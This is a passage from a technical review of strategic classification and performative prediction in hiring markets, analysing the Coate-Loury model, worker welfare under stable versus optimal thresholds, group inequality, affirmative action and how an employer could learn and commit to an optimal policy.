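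- The other 5% train only under the optimal policy. Their chance of getting the job rises from 41% to 80%, which is worth $10,700 to them, but the training costs them at least $12,800. They lose between $2,200 and $3,200 each, and would lose the full $3,200 if they didn't train.

Workers lose about $2,500 on average. If a good hire earns the employer $20,000, the employer gains about $930 per applicant, which is not enough to compensate the workers.

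Unequal stakes sharpen the conflict. In the earlier case where a = 3 and a good hire earns 100 times what a bad one costs, settling for the stable policy is very expensive for the employer but good for workers. Moving to the optimal policy would cut workers' average welfare by 40%, from about $27,100 to $16,200. In the opposite case, where a bad hire costs nine times what a good one earns and retraining ends with no hiring, the optimal policy raises their average welfare from zero to about $10,300.

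Whether the optimal policy makes workers better off depends on which stable policy retraining has reached. In the market with the faulty test, average welfare (again in multiples of M) is 0.04 at the stricter of the two stable policies with some hiring, 0.77 at the more lenient one and 0.67 at the optimum. Workers at the stricter policy would therefore gain a lot if the employer switched to the optimum, but workers at the more lenient one would be better off if it kept retraining.

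In this market, the two measures always agree among stable policies, which suggests why people confuse them. An employer that reacts to its workforce sets a lower threshold when more workers are qualified, so workers like the stable policy with the most qualified workforce best. The employer also prefers it. The measures can disagree under the optimal policy because the employer no longer lowers its threshold as far as the quality of the workforce would justify.

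### The experiments with continuous skill

Somerstep and colleagues report finding the harm to workers when they moved to a richer model, and they list it among the ways in which the benefits of optimal policies are "brittle". The calculations above show that the harm already occurs in the simpler Coate-Loury market, where the wage is fixed. The experiments are still useful because they test whether the conflict persists when skill is a matter of degree.

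In the simulated market, each worker starts with a natural skill y, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A worker can raise it to y′ at a cost of (k/2)(y′−y)², so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. The score x has density (y′+1)x^y′, so a worker with no skill is equally likely to get any score, and more skilled workers tend to score higher. The employer hires everyone at or above a threshold, pays each of them the same wage w, and earns vy′ − 1 from a hire with skill y′. (The paper writes a and c for v and k.) A worker is qualified if hiring them is profitable, which requires a skill above 1/v.

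Somerstep and colleagues kept the wage at 1. They varied the value of skill, v, with the cost of improvement, k, fixed at 5, then varied k with v fixed at 2. They found optimal policies with a standard numerical optimiser. For stable policies, they retrained until two successive thresholds were within 0.001 of each other. They compared profit, the qualified share, and average worker welfare after subtracting the cost of improvement.

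Workers generally had higher welfare under the stable policy, although the optimal policy earned the employer more and generally produced more qualified workers. Experiments with two groups of workers, non-linear production and wages set by competition showed a similar pattern.

The threshold argument accounts for the result with flat wages. Whatever skill a worker chooses, a higher threshold lowers the chance of earning the wage and leaves the cost of reaching that skill unchanged. Every worker is again worse off, so the stable policy can be better for workers only if its threshold is lower than the optimal one. Solving the market for w = 1, k = 5 and v = 2 confirms this:

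| | Stable policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Qualified share | 54.0% | 54.7% |
| Profit per applicant | 0.096 | 0.104 |
| Average worker welfare | 0.83 | 0.73 |

In this case, workers lose about 12% of their welfare, while the share who are qualified rises by less than one percentage point.

The pattern holds only when the stable policy is too lenient. If v were 1.75 instead of 2, hiring nobody would be the only stable policy. A threshold of 0.8 would make the employer a small profit and leave workers better off, since some would be hired.

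The argument also doesn't necessarily hold in markets where the wage responds to the policy. Coate and Loury take the wage as given, and so do the flat-wage experiments. If employers pay more when they expect better workers, a stricter threshold could raise the wage enough to make up for the lost jobs. In the example market with a = 2.8, suppose the employer adopts the optimal threshold and also raises the wage from $28,000 to about $31,700. The average worker is then as well off as under the stable policy, and 79% of workers qualify. If a good hire earned the employer $20,000 before the raise, the employer still makes about $380 more per applicant than it did under the stable policy. But it would make $930 more by adopting the threshold and keeping the wage at $28,000, so an employer that sets its own wage has no reason to give this raise.

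### Does the extra skill make up for the loss?

This definition of welfare arguably takes too narrow a view of skill. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, points out that some effort to satisfy a classifier deserves encouragement, although much of the research on strategic behaviour treats such effort as waste. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, likewise argue that effort is not necessarily a "burden" when it improves people. They count the improvement in people's qualifications as a benefit to society and measure it separately from the benefits to the decision-maker and to individuals.

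Skill can have value outside the job, as the reply says, but it matters who receives that value. Suppose the training also makes workers more employable elsewhere, or they simply enjoy being good at something. Workers who know this will consider it when they decide whether to train, so the benefit acts like a reduction in c, the cost of qualifying. Even if c becomes negative for some people, a higher threshold still leaves every worker worse off.

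The argument is stronger for benefits that workers do not take into account. Skilled people may pay more tax, teach their colleagues or make fewer mistakes that hurt customers. Young people may also underestimate what a skill will be worth to them later. In the example market at a = 2.8, the optimal policy costs about $1,560 per worker after subtracting the employer's gain, and it adds five qualified workers per hundred. Each additional qualified worker would have to bring about $31,000 in such benefits for the policy to produce a net gain.

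The model may also overstate what unqualified workers lose. It assumes that they receive the full wage if hired by mistake, but a real employer might soon dismiss them. In that case they lose less by not being hired, though they still lose something if the job was worth having. A job that someone cannot do might even harm them. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) make this point about credit in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, where a loan to someone who will default can do that person lasting damage. For this reason, their main measure of the cost to applicants leaves out people who should be turned down.

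One can also object to a stricter policy on behalf of the people it rejects. Xie and Zhang define individuals' welfare by how far a policy underestimates their qualifications, and they note that a decision-maker may underestimate people deliberately to make them improve. The optimal hiring policy does something similar when its threshold is above the stable one. It rejects some applicants whom the employer would profit from hiring, in order to preserve other people's incentive to train. At a = 2.8, an applicant who just misses the optimal threshold is qualified with probability 65%, although the employer would profit from hiring anyone above 50%.

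Xie and Zhang prove that one policy can be best for the decision-maker, society and individuals at the same time only under restrictive conditions. In their model, unlike in the hiring market, people change their features first and their qualifications follow. But the example market has the same kind of conflict.

### The comparison with gaming

Somerstep and colleagues contrast their result with that of Milli and colleagues, who found a direct trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the burden it places on the people it classifies. In that earlier model, people can make themselves look more qualified but cannot become so. An institution accepts everyone whose apparent probability of being qualified is at least τ, and people can raise that probability at a cost. The social burden is the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would choose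 to incur it.

Milli and colleagues prove that the burden never falls as τ rises. Accuracy rises with τ up to the optimal threshold and falls after it. An institution that starts from the threshold that is best when nobody games can therefore become more accurate only by raising τ, which puts a greater burden on qualified people.

For example, suppose workers' true probabilities of being qualified are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and looking 0.1 more likely to be qualified uses up half the value of being accepted. Anyone up to 0.2 below the threshold will then game the classifier to reach it. If nobody gamed it, the best threshold would be 0.5.

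| Threshold τ | Accuracy | Social burden, as a share of the value of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 57% |

The optimal threshold is 0.7, because the people who can reach it are exactly those whose true probability is at least 0.5. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable. Milli and colleagues show that the stable thresholds in their model typically form an interval with the optimal threshold at its upper end. They give this as a reason to prefer other stable policies. Here, moving from 0.7 to 0.6 would lower the institution's accuracy by one percentage point and reduce the burden by more than a third.

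The contrast with hiring is smaller than it first appears, because Somerstep and colleagues compare skill in one paper with cost in the other. Milli and colleagues say their trade-off also holds for applicants' utility, the value of acceptance minus what they spend. By that measure, a higher threshold makes applicants worse off in both models. But an employer whose workers really train sometimes gains by lowering a stable threshold, while an institution facing gaming never does. The extra effort also produces something useful in the hiring model, and Milli and colleagues accept that a burden on qualified people might be justified if the classifier led others to improve.

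The two models also differ in what happens when the decision-maker overestimates how strongly people respond. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) compare the assumption that everyone knows the rule and games it perfectly with a broad class of other assumptions. In this class, people never spend more on gaming than acceptance is worth, and lowering the threshold never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Under mild conditions, assuming perfect gaming leads to the highest optimal threshold in the class, and so to the greatest social burden. If some people do not game, the institution may impose an unnecessarily high threshold on everyone.

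In the example market, the same kind of mistake helps the workers. An employer that believes a is 4 when it is really 2.8 expects a better workforce than it will get, so it sets a threshold of 0.42 instead of 0.45, which raises average worker welfare from 0.66 to 0.71.

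## Does the optimal policy close gaps between groups?

So far the employer has faced a single group of workers. Coate and Loury built their model for two groups that employers can tell apart, such as black and white workers. The groups, which they call B and W, have the same training costs, score densities and wage, but the employer may set a different threshold for each. Its profit is then the sum of two separate parts, one for each group. If the market for a single group has several stable policies, B and W can end up at different ones.

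### Self-confirming differences

Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test that has three results: pass, fail and unclear. Suppose 30% of qualified workers pass and 70% get an unclear result, while 80% of unqualified workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. Training costs are uniformly distributed, and the wage equals the highest training cost. A bad hire costs the employer twice what a good hire earns it, so the employer wants to hire anyone whose probability of being qualified is above two thirds.

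If the employer hires only applicants who pass, the incentive gap is 0.3, so 30% of workers qualify. An applicant with an unclear result is then qualified with probability 60%, and the employer is right to reject them. If the employer also hires applicants with unclear results, the incentive gap is 0.8, so 80% of workers qualify. An applicant with an unclear result is then qualified with probability 93%, and the employer is right to hire them. Both policies are stable, and after a small disturbance to either one, retraining returns to it.

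An employer can therefore hire W workers with unclear results, reject B workers with the same results, and hold correct beliefs about both groups. It hires 84% of W workers and 9% of B workers. Coate and Loury call its belief about group B a negative stereotype. The belief is true only because employers act on it, so it is a mistake to attribute the difference to an inherent limitation of B workers. Nobody gains from this. W workers would do just as well if employers treated B workers the same way, and the employer earns 0.09 per B applicant, compared with 0.72 per W applicant, where a good hire earns it 1.

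Not every market allows this. In the example market with a between 1 and 3, retraining takes any partly qualified group to the same stable policy, so differences between otherwise identical groups fade. In the market with the faulty test, these differences can grow. A group that starts just above the tipping point ends up 58% qualified, while one that starts just below ends up with no qualified workers.

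### Optimal policies for identical groups

When the groups are identical, an employer looking for the optimal policy solves the same problem for each group. If that problem has only one solution, both groups face the same threshold and become equally qualified. With the three-result test, the employer would hire everyone who does not fail, and 80% of each group would become qualified. With the faulty test, 60% of each group would become qualified.

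Somerstep and colleagues prove two theorems along these lines. Like Coate and Loury, they call a pair of policies discriminatory if it leaves the groups with different qualification rates. Their high-wage theorem assumes that:

- some threshold θ̃ has an incentive gap above 1−ε, so the test is accurate if ε is small;
- the stakes are equal;
- the wage is above M/(1−ε), so everyone qualifies at θ̃;
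- between 0 and θ̃, the employer's curve (the qualification rate that would justify each threshold) never falls more steeply than a certain slope. The paper calls this slope c. Call it k, since c already stands for the cost of training.

According to the theorem, the groups' qualification rates differ by more than 1−k under some pair of stable policies, but by less than ε under any pair of optimal policies.

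The claim about optimal policies follows from the same kind of profit bounds as the earlier high-wage theorem. The employer earns more than (1−ε)p+ at θ̃, and no policy can earn more than p+π(θ), so more than a fraction 1−ε of each group must qualify under an optimal policy. This argument does not require equal stakes.

In the proof's stable pair, one group is at the zero-hiring point. The other group has a threshold below θ̃, where the employer's curve is still close to 1, so nearly all its members are qualified.

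Such a pair exists, but retraining may not lead to it. In an appendix, Somerstep and colleagues suggest markets in which unqualified workers' scores are spread evenly and qualified workers' scores bunch near the top. Suppose the qualified density is 51x⁵⁰, costs are uniform and the wage is 1.3 times the highest training cost. The theorem then applies with θ̃ = 0.8, ε = 0.21 and k = 0.05, and one stable policy has a threshold of 0.77 with 99.99% of workers qualified. If retraining starts with a group that is 50% qualified, the employer sets a threshold of 0.92, and everyone qualifies. It then hires everyone, so nobody trains, and from then on it hires nobody. Almost every other starting point also ends in zero hiring, so retraining would usually make two groups in this market equal only because the employer hires nobody from either.

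The small k widens the gap in the theorem, but it is also part of the reason retraining overshoots, because a tiny change in the workforce moves the employer's best threshold a long way. Lasting inequality is more plausible in markets like the one with the faulty test, where retraining converges to zero hiring for one group and to a better stable policy for the other.

### The low-wage theorem for groups

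The second theorem states that, at lower wages, some stable pair is unequal and every optimal pair is exactly equal. It assumes that, for any fixed workforce, profit is strongly concave in the threshold, meaning that the slope of profit falls at a rate of at least γ. The reasoning is that if workers respond weakly enough, profit stays concave after they respond, and a strongly concave function has only one maximum.

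To check this, write profit as U(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ is the threshold that selects workers and θ₂ is the threshold that shaped the workforce. When both equal θ, the second derivative of profit is

U″ = ∂₁₁U + 2∂₁₂U + ∂₂₂U.

The printed proof leaves out the middle term. With p+ = p− = 1, this term is

2∂₁₂U = 2w · g(w·D(θ)) · [f₁(θ)² − f₀(θ)²],

which is positive above the peak of the incentive gap if any workers are at the margin, and so works against concavity there. The theorem requires w < γ/(2K₁K₂), where K₁ is an upper limit on g and the score densities, and K₂ is an upper limit on how steep they are. This is not enough once the missing term is back. A condition that does guarantee concavity is

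2wK₁ · [K₁² + K₂(2 + wK₁)] < γ.

The stricter wage limit does not fix the theorem. At θ = 1 profit is zero, and its slope there is zero or positive. A strongly concave function with such a slope at its right-hand end is highest at that end, so hiring nobody is optimal and every other threshold loses money. But a stable policy with some hiring has to make money, because it earns more than hiring nobody would with the same workforce. The concavity that makes the optimal policies equal therefore also rules out the second stable policy, and the stable policies can be unequal only if there is a second one.

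In the example market, the printed limit allows no value of a above 1. Profit is concave only if a is at most one half, and a second stable policy exists only if a is above 1. The theorem's conclusion still holds in this market for every a above 1, because profit has a single peak even though it is not concave. A unique optimum is enough for the conclusion to hold, and Somerstep and colleagues plot a market of their own that has one.

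### When training costs differ

The two theorems apply to groups that differ only in which stable policy they have reached. Real groups may also face different training costs, for example because one has worse schools. In the example market, higher costs mean a lower response strength a. The table compares groups whose costs differ by a quarter.

| Response strengths | Qualified at the stable policies | Gap | Qualified at the optimal policies | Gap |
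|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 33% and 17% | 17 points | 37% and 29% | 9 points |
| 3 and 2.4 | 67% and 58% | 8 points | 74% and 60% | 14 points |

The optimal policy narrows the gap in the first market and widens it in the second. The qualification rate is 1 − 1/a at the stable policy and (2a + 1 − 1/a)/9 at the optimal one. As a increases, the stable rate rises faster than the optimal rate until a reaches 2, after which the optimal rate rises faster.

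An employer that reacts to its workforce sets a stricter threshold for the less qualified group. If thresholds are already too strict, this discourages the group from training and widens the gap. If they are too lenient, the stricter threshold gives the group more reason to train than the other group has, which offsets part of its disadvantage. An employer at the optimal policy adjusts its thresholds less, which weakens both effects.

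Somerstep and colleagues also tested the result in simulations with continuous skill, where the optimal policy did not make the groups more equal. They changed the market in three ways. Improvement costs more for the minority group, in some runs twice as much. Competition between employers sets wages, so each hired worker earns what an employer would expect from someone with that score. Production also depends on the share of workers hired at each skill level, raised to a power α, so the value of hiring from one group now depends on how many workers the employer hires from the other.

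They varied the groups' sizes and costs, and then α. Workers were usually more qualified under the optimal policies, except when α was low enough to make production concave in the share hired. But inequality was about the same under the optimal and stable policies. The experiments change costs, wages and production together, so we cannot tell which change removes the benefit. The table above suggests that unequal costs alone could remove it.

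### One rule for both groups

An employer may have to use one rule for everyone, because the law restricts the use of group membership or because it lacks the data. If the groups are identical except in how many members are qualified, a shared threshold makes them equally qualified after one round, since they face the same incentives, but it does not guarantee a good outcome. In the market with the faulty test, if two groups are the same size and 50% of one and 15% of the other start out qualified, a shared threshold takes both to 58%, although the second group would have fallen to zero under its own threshold. If 20% and 5% start out qualified, a shared threshold takes both to zero, although the first group would have reached 58% under its own threshold.

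Liu and colleagues study groups whose features carry different information. Recommendation letters, for example, tend to describe competent men and women differently. In one of their models, each group has a different perfect rule, a straight line (or a plane, with more than two features) that separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Suppose two groups are the same size and their lines are 45 degrees apart. Applying one group's rule to the other then misclassifies a quarter of that other group and reduces its incentive gap from 1 to one half. If training costs are uniformly distributed and the wage is 80% of the highest cost, 80% of the group whose rule is used qualify, compared with 40% of the other group.

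The rule that retraining picks depends on the stakes. For a given workforce, the profit from using group 1's rule instead of group 2's is proportional to

(π₁ − π₂) · (p+ − p−).

If a good hire earns more than a bad one costs, the employer uses the rule that suits the better-qualified group, which keeps that group ahead. Under a rule halfway between those that suit each group, 60% of each group would qualify, but any small difference between the groups moves the employer away from it. If a bad hire costs more than a good one earns, the employer uses the rule that suits the less qualified group. That group then overtakes the other, the employer switches rules, and the cycle repeats.

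Liu and colleagues do not work out what an employer would do if it anticipated these responses, but this is easy to calculate when costs are uniform. If good hires matter more than bad ones, the best single rule still favours one group completely. With p+ = 2 and p− = 1, it earns 1.025 per applicant, compared with 1 for the halfway rule. If bad hires matter more, the halfway rule is optimal, so an employer that anticipates the responses produces equality between the groups instead of a cycle.

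Separate rules remove the conflict if each group has a perfect rule, because every group then reaches the rate G(w). With imperfect tests, they can do harm. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with credit scores, switching from a joint rule to separate ones raised the final qualification rates of the White and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, though by less than three percentage points. When the researchers chose costs that cluster around two values, one group ended up far less qualified under its own rule than under the joint one from some starting points, much like the group above that starts at 15%.

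### Equal hiring rates and the patronising equilibrium

A regulator could end a self-confirming difference between two groups by making employers use the same threshold for both. But to enforce this, the regulator would need to see everything that employers see. Coate and Loury point out how hard it would be for an outsider to judge whether a university had applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. Hiring rates are easier to observe, so Coate and Loury model affirmative action as a requirement to hire the same share of each group.

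The requirement works if a higher threshold always lowers the share of a group that the employer hires, even after workers respond. Equal hiring rates then imply equal thresholds, so the groups have the same reason to train. In the example market, the share hired is (1−θ)²(1 + 2aθ²), which falls as θ rises for every a up to 4. In other markets, a higher threshold can lead so many more people to qualify that the employer hires a larger share of the group.

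With the three-result test, the requirement reduces the share of B workers who qualify. Suppose B workers are a fifth of the population. The employer has to either raise their hiring rate from 9% to 84% or turn away good W workers, and because there are so few B workers, it loses less by raising their rate. It hires all B workers who pass or get an unclear result, and 71% of those who fail. Since most B workers who fail are now hired anyway, only 23% of the group qualify. The employer then has to hire even more of those who fail, which further weakens the incentive to qualify. The process settles when the employer hires 75% of those who fail and 20% of B workers qualify, down from 30% before the requirement.

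Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The employer hires both groups at the same rate but still believes, correctly, that B workers are less qualified. If the regulator lifts the requirement, the employer goes back to hiring only the B workers who pass. In another equilibrium, 80% of each group qualifies, but the adjustment process moves away from it. Coate and Loury prove that patronising equilibria can also arise when the test has smooth score densities instead of three possible results, if the share hired rises with the threshold over some range below the peak of the incentive gap and group B is small enough.

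The requirement raises the B workers' average welfare, measured as in the previous section, from about 5% of the wage to 82%, because they face a much lower standard. The patronising equilibrium also depends on employers reacting to the workforce they find. An employer using the optimal policy would already treat identical groups identically, so the requirement would not change its decisions.

If the groups have different training costs, equal hiring rates can widen the qualification gap even without a stereotype. In an example with two groups of equal size and response strengths of 3 and 2.4, an employer that reacts to its workforce equalises hiring by raising the first group's threshold from 0.33 to 0.42 and lowering the second group's from 0.42 to 0.32. It then hires 69% of each group, but the qualification gap grows from 8 points to 21. Coate and Loury show that even a modest requirement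 of this kind widens the gap when both thresholds are below the peak of the incentive gap, and narrows it when both are above.

For these reasons they generally prefer to subsidise workers who get the job. The exception is a group at the zero-hiring point, where rewards for getting the job have no effect and equal hiring rates may be the only way to make progress.

### A temporary constraint

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen argue that a hiring constraint can make itself unnecessary. In their model, workers start in a temporary labour market, where employers must hire the same share of each group, and later move to a permanent one, where employers hire freely based on past performance. The groups have the same abilities, but training costs more for workers in a group with a worse reputation, where reputation is the share of the group's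 members who have recently done well at work.

The constraint lets the disadvantaged group into skilled jobs in proportion to its numbers. As its members do well, the group's reputation improves and training becomes cheaper for its next generation, so more of them qualify. Hu and Chen conclude that the groups converge to the same reputation. Once that happens, employers would hire equal shares of each group even without the constraint.

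This differs from the patronising equilibrium because employers in this model see how much each worker has invested in training. A worker who invests less than the group's threshold has no chance of getting in, so a lower threshold doesn't let people succeed without training.

The proof of convergence shows that a difference between groups in the share of qualified workers produces a smaller difference in performance. But it also assumes that the resulting difference in reputation does not produce a larger difference in qualification, which the model does not guarantee. For example, if a ten-point lead in reputation raises the qualified share by 30 points, and half of that difference carries over into performance, the lead grows to 15 points.

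Hu and Chen also argue that when employers want more skilled workers than they can find, the constraint leaves nobody worse off in the long run than hiring without regard to group. Some workers from the advantaged group lose their place in the temporary market, but employers in the permanent market would have rejected them anyway. Hu and Chen don't count the skilled wage these workers would have earned in the temporary job.

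### Equal outcomes as a constraint

An employer could also make equality part of its objective. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose two conditions that a policy should meet once people have responded to it. The groups should be equally productive on average, and the employer should treat them equally. Equal treatment means that the groups have the same hiring rates, the same error rates, the same share of productive workers among those hired, and the same share among those rejected.

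Impossibility results show that, for a fixed population, these standards of equal treatment conflict unless the classifier is perfect or the groups are already equally productive. An employer whose policy changes the population may be able to make the groups equally productive, which would remove the conflict.

A single threshold per group cannot always equalize both productivity and error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that if one group starts with less skill or faces higher training costs, a rule that ignores group membership cannot make the groups equally productive. But equal error rates force the employer to ignore group membership, so it cannot achieve both. In the example market, with response strengths of 3 and 2.4, at most 60% of the second group can qualify, at a threshold of 0.5. The employer could hold the first group to 60% as well by lowering that group's threshold to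 0.28, so that fewer of its members train, but it would then hire 92% of qualified workers in the first group and 75% in the second.

The employer can meet both conditions if it has more to adjust. In a second model, workers have many skills, some improvable and some fixed. The employer gets a noisy measurement of each skill and can weight it differently for each group. The weights on improvable skills determine how much workers train, and the weights on fixed skills let the employer adjust its error rates without affecting training. Somerstep and colleagues prove that policies meeting both conditions exist in this model, and that the employer has more of them to choose from when workers have more skills. The proof assumes normally distributed skills, quadratic training costs, and groups that differ in either initial skill or training costs but not both, although a numerical example suggests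 that the last restriction is unnecessary.

The theorem shows only that equality is possible. It does not establish how skilled the equal groups would be or how much profit the employer would give up. The policies also score the two groups with different weights, which the law may not allow. To compute such a policy, the employer needs a correct model of how each worker will respond.

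## Can an employer find the optimal policy and keep to it?

An employer that reaches the optimal policy has an immediate reason to leave it. In the example market with a = 1.2, the optimal threshold of 0.611 leads 28.5% of workers to qualify and earns 0.071 per applicant. But the best threshold for a workforce that is 28.5% qualified is 0.715, which would earn 0.081. The employer can collect the difference for one round, because the people applying now trained under the old threshold. Later applicants respond to the new one. If the employer goes back to retraining, this is what follows:

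| Round | Threshold | Qualified | Profit | Profit from staying at 0.611 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.715 | 28.5% | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 24.5% | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 22.2% | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 20.7% | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Long run | 0.833 | 16.7% | 0.028 | 0.071 |

The loss in round 2 cancels the gain from round 1, and the employer falls further behind in each later round. When a is above 2, the employer is tempted to be more lenient. At a = 2.8, for example, lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.31 raises profit from 0.460 to 0.481 for one round.

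Farina and Perdomo note that an optimal policy can exist even where no policy is stable. In the earlier market, where training costs everyone $12,000, the only stable policy is to hire nobody. If the employer instead sets a threshold just above 0.28, everyone trains and the employer earns 0.92 per applicant. If it then hires everyone, it earns 1 per applicant for one round and nothing after that.

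### What could hold the employer to its policy?

A patient employer has more reason to keep to the optimal policy. Let δ be the value to the employer today of one unit of profit in the next round. If the only choice at a = 1.2 were between holding 0.611 forever and retraining forever, the employer would hold 0.611 whenever δ is above about 0.40. With four-year rounds, this includes any firm that discounts future profit by less than about 20% a year. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years, before the next round, may prefer to retrain.

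Small departures are harder to resist. Suppose workers respond to the last threshold they saw. An employer choosing a steady threshold then weighs the effect on selection now against δ times the effect on the next workforce. In the example market the two balance at

θ = (1 + δa) / (a(1 + 2δ)).

The threshold is the stable one when δ is 0 and the optimal one when δ is 1. With δ = 0.5 and a = 1.2, the employer sets a threshold of 0.667 and earns 0.067 per applicant, capturing about nine tenths of the possible improvement over the stable policy. Imperfect commitment lowers profit only slightly because profit is nearly flat around its maximum.

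Workers may also foresee the temptation. An announcement then achieves nothing, because they expect the employer to choose whatever threshold suits the workforce once it has trained. Only a stable policy is consistent with that expectation. Reputation can make an announcement credible. Suppose workers believe the employer until it breaks its word, and expect the stable threshold from then on. If it breaks its word, the employer loses 0.043 in every later round, so it keeps to the threshold of 0.611 as long as δ is above about 0.20.

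Reputation works only if workers notice a change in the hiring rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that most institutions keep their models private, so people see decisions and have to guess the rule. Workers in the hiring model need to know only the incentive gap. Liu and colleagues assume that they judge it from how people in their own group have fared. At the optimal threshold, 63% of trained applicants and 15% of untrained ones get the job, a gap of 48 points. Raising the threshold to 0.715 narrows the gap to 41 points. A school that tracks 50 trained and 50 untrained leavers would typically misjudge the gap by 8 or 9 points, so it could easily miss the change.

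A published cut-off score is much easier to check. It works best if workers also know roughly how trained and untrained people score, since they cannot work out what training is worth from the cut-off alone. If only a share s of workers see the cut-off before deciding whether to train, and the rest correctly guess the employer's final choice, the employer settles on the cut-off given by the formula above with s in place of δ. An employer could also hand the decision to someone who does not share its temptation, such as an examining board that sets the pass mark.

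### What hiring records leave out

An employer that is willing to commit to a threshold still has to find the right one, and its ordinary records show only one point on the curve π(θ), because every applicant in them responded to the same policy. In two earlier examples, the records at a threshold of 0.4 were identical, with 60% of workers qualified. A threshold of 0.5 would have led the other 40% to train in one market but not the other, and an employer could not learn which market it was in by collecting more data at 0.4.

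The employer can find out whether the other workers would respond by trying the 0.5 policy. Its profit rises from 0.36 to 0.75 if they respond and falls to 0.35 if they don't. The experiment therefore risks only 0.01 of profit here, but it takes as long as the workers take to train. Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no solution when an institution has to learn from real responses that arrive this slowly.

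Employers also see only how the people they hire perform, which can make a bad policy look good. When the employer in the table raises its threshold from 0.611 to 0.715, the share of its hires who are qualified rises from 62% to 71%. If it then stays at 0.715, the next workforce is less qualified, but the share among its hires is 66%, still above the original 62%. An employer that tracked only the quality of its hires would call the change a success, even though its profit had fallen.

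The employer can get around this by using test scores, because rejected applicants have scores too. In the example market, qualified applicants score 2/3 on average and unqualified ones 1/3, so the average over all applicants is (1+π)/3. The employer can estimate π from that average without knowing who is qualified. With 1,000 applicants, the estimate is typically off by two or three percentage points.

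Finding the optimal policy requires knowing the two score densities, but an employer cannot learn them at low scores if it never hires people with those scores. It could learn them by hiring a few rejected applicants at random. At the optimal threshold with a = 1.2, only 15% of rejected applicants are qualified, so hiring one in fifty of them would cost the employer about 14% of its profit.

### Following the slope of profit

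*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) explains that to reach the optimum instead of a stable point, an employer needs to follow a gradient that includes the population's response.

Somerstep and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind for markets where skill varies continuously. In each round, the employer publishes a policy and samples some workers. It calculates how a small change in the policy would change each worker's skill by differentiating the condition under which the worker's current choice is optimal. It then simulates test scores for those skills, estimates the slope of its profit with respect to the policy, and adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that increases profit. The slope accounts for the policy's effect on who gets hired, its effect on workers' skills, and the effect of those skills on test scores.

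The algorithm assumes that the employer knows exactly how workers respond and how skill produces scores. Somerstep and colleagues defend the assumption about scores by arguing that the employer designs the interview or test, or can otherwise estimate the relationship from data. The assumption about workers is much stronger. It removes most of the difficulty, because the employer then has to learn only how skilled workers are to begin with. In their demonstrations, they ran the algorithm for 20 rounds on a simulated population of 1,000 workers, sampling 100 each round. An employer with that much knowledge could run the rounds on a computer and never deploy a bad policy, but one that deployed the policy from each round and waited for workers to respond would need 20 cohorts.

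Somerstep and colleagues call the case where the employer doesn't know how workers will respond an open problem. In the example market, the employer could estimate the missing slope from its last two thresholds. Suppose it starts at the stable threshold of 0.833 with a = 1.2, tries 0.80, and then changes the threshold each time by 0.3 times its estimate of the slope of profit. Its next thresholds are 0.71, 0.63 and 0.59, and the last two each earn within 1% of the optimal profit once workers have adjusted. But this calculation assumes the employer knows the qualification rates exactly. Moving from 0.833 to 0.80 raises the rate by only 2.5 points, no more than the error in an estimate from 1,000 test scores. To estimate the slope reliably, the employer would have to try thresholds further apart or have many more applicants.

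### Estimating the response first

Miller and colleagues' two-stage method first estimates how the data respond to the model, then optimises. The first stage deploys randomly chosen models, records the data each produces, and fits a straight-line relationship between the model and the shift in the data. It also collects data under a neutral model that causes no shift. The second stage computes the best model for the estimated response, without further deployments.

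For a model with d parameters, the two-stage method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest possible loss. General methods that only try nearby models need about d²/Δ² samples. In the loan simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, a few thousand samples were enough for the two-stage method, while a trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million.

A hiring threshold is a single number, so d is 1 and the saving comes only from Δ. A straight line also doesn't describe how workers respond to the threshold. In the market with a = 3, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 both produce a workforce that is 27% qualified. An employer that fitted a line through those two points would wrongly conclude that the threshold has no effect on how many workers are qualified.

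*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2025) solves this for the Coate-Loury model. The employer tries several thresholds and plots the qualification rate against the wage multiplied by the incentive gap. Since π(θ) = G(w·D(θ)), each trial reveals one point of G, the distribution of training costs. G can only rise, and the method assumes no particular formula for it. The employer then uses the estimated curve to compute π(θ) for thresholds it has never tried. Bracale and colleagues also prove that workers need not calculate carefully. The method can describe any response in which qualification rises with the incentive gap, and if the employer misjudges what the job is worth to workers, the estimated training costs offset the error.

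Their full algorithm alternates between exploring and using what it has learned, in episodes that double in length. Over M rounds, the total shortfall from the optimal policy grows no faster than about M^(1/(1+η)), where η measures how quickly the estimated response approaches the true one. If η were one half, halving this limit on the average shortfall per round would take about eight times as many rounds.

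An employer that loses money on its mistakes has to choose its trial thresholds carefully. At a = 1.2, thresholds picked uniformly at random lose an average of 0.13 per applicant even after workers adjust, nearly five times what the stable policy earns. The employer can avoid most of this loss because it knows which direction to move the threshold. Fewer than half its workers are qualified at the stable policy, which means the threshold is too strict. Lowering it from 0.833 to 0.7 cuts profit from 0.028 to 0.010 while the old workforce is still applying, then raises it to 0.061 once workers adjust. An employer that judged the trial by its first round would therefore end it before profit rose.

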